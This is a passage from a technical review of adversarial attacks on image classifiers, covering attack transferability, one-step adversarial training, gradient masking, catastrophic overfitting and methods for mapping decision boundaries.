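| 100 steps, one source | 100% | 0% to 4% |
| One step, one source | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| 100 steps, four sources | 63% to 99% | 11% to 46% |
| One step, four sources | 0% to 1% | 0% to 1% |

The iterative attack always reached its target on the single network it was built on, but other networks almost never assigned the target label. Increasing the distortion from about 23 to 31 did not improve transfer. The one-step attack provides little evidence about whether networks share target regions, because it hit the target on only one image in a hundred even on its source network. This rate is similar to the 2% that Carlini and Wagner found for random ImageNet targets.

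Liu and colleagues' remedy was to attack several networks at once, on the theory that an image that fools four networks is more likely to fool a fifth. For source networks that give the target class probabilities p₁ to p₄, the attack minimises

−log(¼p₁ + ¼p₂ + ¼p₃ + ¼p₄)

The attack used four networks at a time. In each of 100 rounds, it computed an Adam update for each network and added all four updates to the image. The hit rate on the fifth network, which was left out of the attack, was 46% for ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. When a ResNet was left out, the other two ResNets were among the four sources, which probably helped. The images had a distortion of about 30. Single-source attacks with about the same distortion reached at most 5%, so the size of the distortion does not explain the improvement.

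Attacking four networks together also made untargeted iterative attacks transfer better than one-step attacks, the reverse of the usual ranking. At a distortion of about 17, the iterative attacks gave the fifth network an error rate of 94% to 100%, compared with 74% to 81% for one-step attacks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. They suspect that a single step along the combined gradient therefore works poorly against each network.

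Networks sometimes agree on a wrong label even when the attack is untargeted. When two networks both misclassified an image from an untargeted iterative attack on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time. For one step along the normalised gradient, the range was 13% to 35%. This is far more agreement than random guessing among 999 wrong labels would produce. However, random guessing is a poor baseline because networks tend to give certain labels to heavily altered images, whatever the attack. "Jigsaw puzzle" alone accounted for 7% to 15% of each network's predictions on the iterative attack's images.

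Liu and colleagues also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged the service's labels to be close to the target for 18% of the images computed on four networks and 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Independent teams soon had the same difficulty. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at NIPS, a machine learning conference, for which Google researchers collected 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defended classifiers. The researchers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images, with ε between 4 and 16. An attack scored 1 if it succeeded on every image against every defence.

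The best untargeted attack scored 0.78 and the best targeted attack 0.40. The organisers' own FGSM attack scored 0.35 in the untargeted contest, and their 20-step targeted attack scored 0.20 in the targeted contest. Even 0.40 overstates how well target labels transferred. The winning team saw no targeted transfer in its experiments, so it attacked several commonly used networks directly, and many of its hits were probably on defences built from those networks. The second-placed team also reported poor targeted transfer. The third-placed team's ten-step attacks on single networks lowered other networks' accuracy, but their target hit rates on those networks were close to zero. *CAAD 2018* (2018), an entry in a later contest, describes the same failure with a larger budget and several source networks.

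These reports seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' success, but the conditions differed. An ε of 16 keeps the perturbation's root mean square at or below 16, about half of what Liu and colleagues used. The winning team also took only 20 to 40 steps, and many of the defences were adversarially trained.

The untargeted winner was itself an iterative attack. It took ten steps against eight networks at once and used momentum, which means that each step followed a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

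gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,  xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

Here J is the loss for the correct class, and μ, which the team set to 1, controls how much earlier gradients count. The team argued that one step "underfits" the source model, that plain iteration "overfits" it, and that momentum keeps the direction steadier. The attack scored more than twice as high as the FGSM baseline, but it also used more networks, so the extra steps cannot explain the whole gain.

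### Hundreds of steps

Most early tests of targeted transfer stopped after about 20 steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, let the attacks run for 300, with ε = 16 on 1,000 images from the competition's development set. Their attacks combined momentum, smoothed gradients and a random resizing and padding of the image before each gradient computation. They compared cross-entropy with a simpler loss, −zₜ, which rewards only a higher target logit. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a network with a different architecture, the target hit rates were:

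| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Target logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The two losses perform almost equally well at 20 steps but differ by 30 points at 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the target-logit test five times and got an average of 71.8% at 300 steps.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the cross-entropy gradient, which weakens as the source model becomes confident in the target class. That can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks use only the signs of the accumulated gradient. The losses' gradients also differ in direction. Part of each cross-entropy step lowers the logits of the classes that compete most strongly with the target on the source model, and those classes may be different on another network.

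The random resizing mattered more than momentum or smoothing, neither of which did much for targeted transfer alone. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, provide figures that separate these additions from the number of steps. Their target hit rates from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, also with ε = 16, were:

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
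|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative sign attack | 1.8% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| With random resizing | 6.3% | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| With resizing, momentum and smoothing | 8.3% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| The same, with reverse perturbation | 8.3% | 40.1% | 74.5% |

The reverse perturbation in the last row begins after 100 steps. Before each later step, the attack searches near the current image for the small change that most raises the target's loss, and computes the gradient there. This favours images whose neighbours also have low loss, which are more likely to stay in the target class when another network's boundary is slightly different. The search takes eight extra gradients per step, so the full attack needs about 2,800 gradients per image.

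Targeted attacks need many steps to make another model predict the chosen label, and one step rarely produces that label even on the source model. These results contradict the view that iteration harms transfer, at least for targeted attacks. Overfitting to the source model is still a problem, since the plain iterative attack's success rate on other models levels off at around 5% however long it runs. The remedies that work make the attack depend less on the exact source model.

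The evidence is less clear for untargeted attacks. Between the same two networks, Qin and colleagues' plain attack caused errors on 76.1% of images after 10 steps, 88.0% after 100 and 87.4% after 400, so running longer helped at first and then made little difference. But they did not test a single step, so their results don't contradict FGSM's small lead among the Inception networks at equal ε.

Success also depends heavily on which networks are used and which class is targeted. With the target-logit loss and 300 steps, Zhao and colleagues' hit rate was at most 5.3% from Inception v3 to any of the other three networks, and 0.9% from VGG-16 to Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer only between Inception networks, which may have been an unusually hard case for iterative attacks. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the hit rate with cross-entropy fell from 89.9% when the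 target was the source's second-ranked class to 25.1% when it was the lowest-ranked. With the target-logit loss, the hit rate fell less, from 83.8% to 52.8%. This fits the earlier sign that targeting the least likely class limited transfer between the Inception networks more than iteration did.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ImageNet, where Zhao and colleagues consider targeted transfer much harder than on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the percentages are a poor guide to ten-class problems. Adding more steps also eventually stops helping. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted images on six commercial models that take both pictures and text. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. Each attack targeted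 a second image instead of a class from a fixed list, so the result shows that long targeted attacks can transfer to current systems but does not locate a boundary between two classes.

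## What happens when models are trained against one-step attacks

In the tests so far, researchers varied the attack and kept the model fixed, but adversarial training changes the model too. At every training step, the researcher attacks the current model, gives the attacked images their correct labels and updates the weights to fit them. One-step attacks are popular for this because they take less compute. A hundred passes through the CIFAR-10 training images require about five million attacked images, and *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that such a run took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and 7,000 seconds with PGD.

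Training can lower a model's error on one-step adversarial images either by moving the decision boundary away from the original images or by changing the gradient so that a single step no longer leads to the boundary. Both changes defeat the one-step attack, but only moving the boundary makes the model more robust. These experiments show how inaccurately a one-step attack can measure a boundary that an iterative attack still reaches.

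### Training on the least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet against "step l.l.", the one-step attack that targets the least likely class. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of an ordinary image. They drew ε at random from 0 to 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale) for every image, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value.

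The trained network classified about 77.5% of ordinary images correctly, less than a point below the undefended one. Its accuracy under attack was:

| Attack on the least likely class | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Undefended network, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 29.5% |
| Iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

At ε = 16, the trained network's accuracy is 73.9% under the one-step attack but 1.5% under the iterative attack with the same target and budget. Nearly every image could therefore still be moved into a wrong class within that budget. Training did push the boundary back a little, since accuracy under the targeted iterative attack at ε = 2 rose from 23.3% to 29.1%. Under the untargeted iterative attack, however, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one at every budget.

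Using a larger network widened the gap between accuracy on one-step and iterative adversarial images. Adversarially trained networks with twice the usual number of filters were almost as accurate on one-step images as on ordinary ones, but no network came close to that under iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative images, but this did not improve robustness on ImageNet.

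### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with untargeted FGSM instead, it correctly classified 87.0% of the attacked images at ε = 16 but 76.6% of the clean ones. The network therefore misclassified at least 5,200 of the 50,000 validation images in their original form but classified them correctly after the attack.

FGSM computes its gradient from the loss J(x, s), which contains the correct class s, so the pattern of brightened and darkened pixels depends on s. Because a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, a network trained on millions of these patterns can learn to identify s from them. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not.

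Aiming at the least likely class avoids label leaking because the attacker takes that class from the network's own output. The attacked image then depends only on the original image and the weights, so the attack cannot add information about the correct label. A network trained and tested this way had 72.0% accuracy on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. Choosing a random target also avoids label leaking. Iterative attacks did not leak labels even when they used the true one, presumably because the patterns they add are more varied.

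Networks trained on targeted adversarial images also resisted untargeted FGSM. After 90,000 training steps, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 72.5% for training with random targets and 72.2% for training with the least likely class as the target, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network. Training on untargeted FGSM images made with the predicted label instead of the true one gave only 40.0%.

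The effect is much smaller on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' original FGSM paper and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed the leaks because the attack caused far more errors.

### A training objective with a loophole

Label leaking cannot explain the 1.5%, because the attack that trained that network never used the true label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network and found a more general problem. Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the loss at the worst image within ε of the original. One-step training minimises it at the image that one step happens to find:

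J(x′, s), where x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

In this expression, the weights determine both the loss at x′ and, through the gradient, which image x′ is. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore bring the training loss close to zero without becoming robust. It can shape its loss near x so that the gradient there leads to a harmless image, while the loss stays high at other images within the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues call this solution a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradient no longer points to nearby adversarial images even though they exist.

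The researchers compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the iterative attack to approximate the unknown worst case. On the undefended network, the one-step attack produced 19% as much loss as the iterative attack. After adversarial training, it produced 7% as much. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full ε, these similarities would mean that they moved 56.5% of pixels in the same direction before adversarial training and 51% after, close to the 50% expected by chance.

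The gradient's average norm was larger in the trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the gradient was pointing in an unhelpful direction rather than vanishing. Tramèr and colleagues also looked for many perpendicular changes that all partly followed the gradient and all caused an error. At budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of correctly classified images and 90 or more for most of the others.

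Adversarial training also made the one-step attack produce weaker images when run on the trained network, so the network had not just memorised a defence against one kind of image. One-step images from the undefended Inception v3 made another network, Inception v4, misclassify 39.2% of the time, compared with 31.1% for images from the adversarially trained version.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment with untargeted FGSM, using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. On one convolutional network, the loss produced by the one-step attack fell from 17% of the iterative attack's loss to about zero. On a fully connected network, which stayed close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. This fits their account, since a network has to make its loss more curved to exploit the loophole.

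### Transferred images and a random first step

An attacker who computes images on a different network does not use the masked gradient. Tramèr and colleagues compared such transferred images with direct attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. All the attacks aim at the least likely class with ε = 16, and the figures are error rates:

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on step l.l. | Inception-ResNet v2 trained on step l.l. |
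|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One step on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, best of four other source networks | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two iterative steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

A direct attack on the undefended network is much stronger than a transferred one, as usual, but for the trained networks the transferred attack is stronger. Attacking the trained Inception v3 with its own gradient adds 4.6 points to its error rate, while images transferred from Inception v4 add 14.3. This is a clear sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who knows less about the network does more damage.

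The random-start attack in the fourth row still computes only one gradient. It first moves every pixel up or down by α at random, then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step from the new point x₁:

x₁ = x + α · (random signs),  x′ = x₁ − (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(x₁, t))

With α = 8 and ε = 16, the gradient step is only half as long as in the ordinary attack, but the error rate of the trained Inception v3 still rises from 26.6% to 64.8%. The misleading gradient must therefore be confined to a small area around each image. On this network, the attack also causes more errors than two iterative steps, the first of which follows the gradient at the original image. A random first step therefore worked better here than one along the gradient. The other trained network was slightly more vulnerable to the two iterative steps.

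The random start also helped against undefended networks, which suggests that their loss is also less smooth very close to the image. However, the resulting adversarial images transferred less well, and the attack was not reliable for training. An MNIST network trained on the untargeted version classified over 90% of such images correctly but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack, so it too had learned to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust to an iterative one.

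To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training images on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network cannot influence. For Inception v3, the worst error rate over a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The one-step attack again reached 13% to 18% of the loss reached by the iterative attack, close to the 19% for the undefended model. But direct iterative attacks succeeded about as often as before. The method restored much of the gradient's usefulness to one-step attacks but did not move the decision boundary far.

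### Training on the most confusing class

Wang and Zhang argue that one-step training can work on CIFAR-10 if the target is chosen well. Untargeted adversarial images leak the label, and images aimed at the least likely class are too weak. Wang and Zhang instead aim at the most confusing class, meaning the most likely wrong one, and start from a random point within the perturbation budget. They report that training this way gives about the same robustness as PGD training.

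The full method also moves some of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the resulting model had 63.7% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for a standard PGD-trained model.

Targeting the most confusing class protects less completely against label leaking than targeting the least likely class. When the model classifies an image correctly, the most confusing class is the second-ranked class, which can be read from the model's output. When the model is wrong, the most confusing class is the top-ranked class, and picking it as the target requires knowing the correct label. The attack then still carries some information about the label, although much less than untargeted FGSM does.

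The 63.7% figure may also overstate robustness. Wang and Zhang aimed for small gradients because they had found that the squared gradient norm averaged 3.8 on an adversarially trained model and 395 on an undefended one. A small gradient may mean that the loss is flat all around the image, but it can also make a cross-entropy attack stall while adversarial images remain. This happened with the CIFAR-10 model on which Croce and Hein found that gradients rounded to zero. The main comparison used cross-entropy, so part of the 16.5-point gain could come from a weaker attack.

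In a side experiment, they tested the effect of the number of gradients more directly by training one model with seven PGD steps of size 2 and another with two steps of size 8. Under the 100-step attack, the accuracies were 47.2% and 46.2%, so training evidently does not need a near-perfect attack. A second gradient from a different point may be enough to remove most of the advantage of bending the loss near the image.

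### Catastrophic overfitting

All the remaining training experiments come from later research, which used smaller images and untargeted FGSM or its variants. Their "accuracy under attack" counts any wrong label as a failure. These experiments show how training affects the gradient and the decision boundary, but not how often a one-step attack would reach a chosen class.

In these experiments, one-step training often works well at first and then fails abruptly. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a residual network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10) suddenly dropped towards zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it also appears on test images, so the network is overfitting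 to the attack and not to particular images. It occurred at budgets above 5/255 with plain FGSM, and a random start raised that limit to 8/255.

After the collapse, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the FGSM direction and varied the length of the step. Longer steps normally cause more errors, but the collapsed model's accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and then rose again, because the image had left its class's region and re-entered it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same distorted boundary in a model that looks robust at the largest perturbation but fails at smaller ones.

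An invented example shows how this can come about. Let u be the length of the step in levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and suppose that the correct class's lead over the best other class is

m(u) = 0.2(u − 1)(u − 3)

The correct class has a lead of 0.6 on the original image. The lead shrinks at first, so the gradient direction is correct. For steps between 1 and 3 levels, the lead is negative and the classifier is wrong. At the full step of 8 levels, the lead is 7.0, so the classifier is more confident about the attacked image than about the original.

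A fixed-budget test with ε = 8 would count this image as robust, but a search using the same gradient to find the shortest successful step would find an error just past 1 level. A search that starts at 8 and tries only longer steps after a failure would miss this error. The choice of step length can therefore cause some of the failures that seem to come from a bad gradient.

That is not the whole problem, as the order of events shows. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli restarted training just before the collapse and tested the network batch by batch:

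| Batches | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Steps along the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Stays high | Longer steps cause more errors |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Steps of every length lose their effect |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Short steps cause the most errors |

The decision boundary became distorted along the FGSM direction only after the model had lost its robustness, so the distortion cannot have caused the loss. In the middle period, changing the step length would not have made the one-step attack effective.

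The distortion also depends on the training attack, because each network exploited a weakness in the particular one-step rule it trained on. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network with a single step of DeepFool, which sets the step length from the estimated distance to the boundary. This network collapsed more slowly, over about 30 passes through the data, and longer steps remained more effective than short ones. The distance estimate failed, so the steps became too short to cause errors.

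*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the distortion produced by a Frank–Wolfe attack to detect, with little compute, when an FGSM-trained model collapses. Under an L∞ limit, each step of the attack moves the image part of the way toward the corner of the permitted range given by the signs of the gradient. The image ends up close to one corner if successive gradients agree, but if they disagree, the steps partly cancel and the total distortion is small. As an FGSM-trained model collapsed, the distortion of a ten-step attack fell along with the model's accuracy. A two-step version detected the collapse even though it fooled the model on only 16% of images.

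### The collapse at close range

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in more detail. Pan trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between one saved version and the next, these measurements changed:

| Measurement | Before | After 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
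| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Before the collapse, the cosine was 0.82, so one gradient gave nearly the same direction as ten. At that stage the one-step attack was a good guide to the nearby boundary, far better than on Tramèr and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network, where the cosine was 0.13. The networks, budgets and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, one-step training can evidently produce a model on which one-step attacks work well as probes, and then undo this within minutes.

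An attack with a few more gradient steps can still be an unreliable test. In a separate measurement with more frequent checkpoints, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the model. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so the attack could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting point, which is less than the budget allows. Pan attributes the failure to gradient masking, which stalls short attacks before they reach the boundary.

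The cosine between attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, which made it an earlier warning sign than success rates. Images also lost robustness at different times. Among 1,000 validation images, 16% of those that had been robust lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the typical image. These images started with a smaller logit margin for the correct class, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest.

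### Three explanations from 2026

Pan attributes the collapse to the path the weights take. Pan kept a running average of past weights, and the averaged model's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss changes so little along this line, training does not push the weights back.

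This account explains convincingly why the model does not recover, but it is weaker on why the weights go there in the first place. Pan treats the movement as random drift with no consistent direction, but concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually moves too. The measurements come from that kind of training, so something seems to be pushing the weights steadily in one direction. The loophole that Tramèr and colleagues described is an obvious candidate.

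Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the training step. In a collapsed model, accuracy along the FGSM direction was low at a step of 2/255 but high at 6/255, and the pattern reversed in the opposite direction. They call this "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the model fits the few places where a fixed step lands but not the space between them.

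Their remedy compares the gradient g at the start of the step with the gradient g′ at the attacked image. Training computes g′ almost for free when it updates the weights. With p for the signs of g, the longest step in the next batch is

α₀ / (1 − v), where v = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

The method averages v over past batches and caps the step at 2ε. If the loss is linear, v is 1 and the step has its maximum length. With the paper's α₀ of 0.02, the step is about 10 levels when v is 0.5 and about 5 when v is 0. Each pixel then moves by a random amount up to that length.

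The older ImageNet result is evidence against a fixed step length being the only cause. Kurakin and colleagues varied ε for every image, and their network still failed under the iterative attack. But they did not vary the direction, which Teymourian and colleagues also consider important. The *SORA* experiments suggest that choosing the right length matters more than varying it at random. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, removing the random lengths lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the rule based on v lowered it to 17.2%.

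Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a third account in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, likening the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a planted pattern. On this view, the FGSM perturbation contains a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to recognise the pattern instead of the object. Their collapsed CIFAR-10 model, trained with random starts at 16/255, had 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD-10. When they added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class, the collapse did not occur, and accuracy under PGD-10 ended at 34.0%.

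This is close to label leaking and has the same limit, because a pattern that reveals the correct class can arise only if the attack uses that class. The network trained on attacks that target the least likely class had no such pattern to learn from, yet it still developed a masked gradient. It may never have been robust before it failed, so it is not certain to be a case of catastrophic overfitting, but it shows that a model can defeat a one-step attack without leaked labels. The loophole in the training objective accounts for both cases, and leaked labels, fixed step lengths and weak resistance to drift probably make it easier to exploit.

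### How the remedies perform

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty training methods with the same networks, training schedule and data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Main idea | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% | 1,996 s |
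| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | Random start beyond the budget | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% | 1,941 s |
| SSAT | Shortest step that causes an error | 38.3% ± 1.6 | 18.8% | 2,121 s |
| GradAlign | Similar gradients at nearby points | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | Locally linear loss | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 21.2% | 2,943 s |
| NuAT | Consistent outputs around each image | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% | 2,937 s |
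| LIET | No label information in the attack | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | Many steps | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% | 7,027 s |

The best one-step methods nearly match PGD training with less than half the compute. LIET's strong results on both datasets support the idea that label information contributes to the problem. SSAT addresses the distorted boundary directly by training on the shortest step that fools the model, but on CIFAR-10 it gains almost nothing over plain FGSM. That fits the finding that the distortion comes after the loss of robustness.

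The benchmark makes collapses look milder than they are. Pan and Yao test the version of each model that did best under PGD-10 on held-out images, usually one saved before the collapse, and they average the weights. Plain FGSM training therefore gets 37.3% instead of a score near zero. ELLE's large spread shows that this precaution can fail. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce its average and standard deviation.

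A 50-step PGD attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. SSAT's accuracy was 51.5% under a 50-step PGD attack and 38.3% under AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks. For PGD training with averaged weights, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than 4 points.

Pan later used the same benchmark to test a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 8 points. On CIFAR-10, the underlying method collapsed in two of four runs without the safeguard and in none of four with it. The runs with the safeguard averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that four successes in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The safeguard failed with plain FGSM training.

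Success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets. When Teymourian and colleagues trained models on PathMNIST, the N-FGSM model had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for the model trained with their own method. The N-FGSM model still classified 74.9% of ordinary images correctly.

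## Measuring decision boundaries with attacks

Mapping a decision boundary takes many attacked images, which makes cheap one-step attacks attractive, but each measurement can mislead in several ways.

### One image and one target

If a targeted attack turns an image x with label s into an image x′ with label t, the straight line between the two images must cross a decision boundary. The attacked image x′ usually lies past that crossing. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) measured distances to the nearest boundary and found that natural images were on average slightly closer to it than adversarial ones.

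To locate the crossing for one image and one target, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the classifier labels x correctly.
2. Run an attack towards t and check that the result has valid pixel values and the label t.
3. Record the size of x′ − x in the chosen norm. This is an upper bound on the distance to the region of t.
4. Classify images at small, equal intervals along the line from x to x′, and find the first one with label t.
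5. Take that image and the one just before it, classify the midpoint, and keep the half that has label t at only one end. Repeat until the interval is short enough.
6. Record the position as a tighter upper bound, and note which label comes just before t.

Ten halvings shrink an interval to about a thousandth of its length. Skipping the fourth step and bisecting the whole line can miss the first crossing. Suppose the line is 8 levels long on the 0 to 255 scale, and the label is "dog" up to 1, "cat" from 1 to 2, "dog" again up to 5.3 and "cat" after that. Bisection tests 4 (dog), 6 (cat), 5 (dog) and 5.5 (cat), and converges to 5.3. The first cat image is at 1, so the recorded distance is more than five times the true distance. A scan in steps of half a level finds the earlier crossing, though it could still miss a stretch shorter than half a level.

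Real networks can switch repeatedly between right and wrong predictions along a line too. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, as a photograph was moved along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction became wrong, then right, wrong, right and wrong again. Training a network against one-step attacks can produce the same pattern. A line may also pass through a third class before reaching the target class t, so the first error and the first point classified as t can be at different distances.

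The measured distance also depends on the direction of the line. If the boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from x, a line at an angle θ to the shortest path crosses it at a distance of d / cos θ. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, that is typically about 55 times as far. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured such distances on MNIST and on DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps, using line searches in steps of 0.05. The boundary was closest along a one-step attack direction, farther towards another class, and farthest in random directions.

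Random directions also reveal little about the boundary's shape. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) found that for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary has the same order of magnitude in any randomly chosen subspace.

### Maps of planes through an image

A researcher can also classify every point on a plane through the image and colour each point by its label. Researchers call these maps church window plots, after stained glass (*DeepAdversaries*, 2021). One axis usually follows an attack direction and the other is perpendicular to it. *DeepAdversaries* scales both axes separately for each image, which makes its maps hard to compare across images.

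Liu and colleagues mapped a plane through an ImageNet photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient for an untargeted attack, and the other was a random perpendicular direction. They classified images across this plane with all five of their networks. ResNet-50 produced 9 different labels, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 produced 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet produced 21 each. Each network's map therefore lacks at least 979 of the 1,000 labels.

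The map helps explain why the one-step attack hit its target on only about 1% of images, no matter how large the change was. The attack searches along a single line, which can't contain more labels than a plane that includes it. But the map is indirect evidence, because it covers one photograph and uses an untargeted gradient, while a targeted attack follows a different gradient for each target.

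A second map shows that the target region exists. Liu and colleagues drew it using the direction from the same photograph to a targeted image that they had computed iteratively on four networks. All five networks had a region with the target label on this plane, though it was much smaller for ResNet-101, which they had left out of the attack.

The first map also shows that the image left the correct region much sooner when moved backwards along the gradient than in the random direction. This is unexpected, because moving backwards along the gradient should make the network more confident in the correct label. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the gradient changing as the image moves.

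For CIFAR images, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows maps of several planes through one test image. Counts over many images come from a different kind of experiment. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, drew lines from 5,000 correctly classified images in each of three datasets. They compared each image with a second image, then brightened every pixel that was brighter in the second and darkened the rest, all by the same amount r. They tried 200 values of r from 0 to 1 and recorded whether a randomly chosen target label ever appeared:

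| Dataset and network | Second image from a non-target class | Second image from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

These rates imply that a typical line crosses about two of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, four of 99 on CIFAR-100 and five of 999 on ImageNet. The number of wrong classes a line crosses grows far more slowly than the number of classes in the dataset, so a line is much less likely to cross a particular wrong class on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

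On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack reached 51% of random targets, more than either kind of line. On ImageNet it reached only 2%, compared with 10.1% for lines based on a picture of the target class. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that on ImageNet a single gradient can be less useful for reaching a class than one picture from that class.

### Estimating the size of a boundary

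Burfitt and colleagues use FGSM to estimate how much decision boundary a part of pixel space contains. In a 3,072-dimensional space, the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface. They call the size of this surface its volume, which is analogous to the length of a curve on a flat page. They expected networks that classify well to have smaller, simpler boundaries.

They measure this volume indirectly, through a thin tube containing every point within ε of the boundary. For small ε,

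tube volume ≈ 2ε × boundary volume

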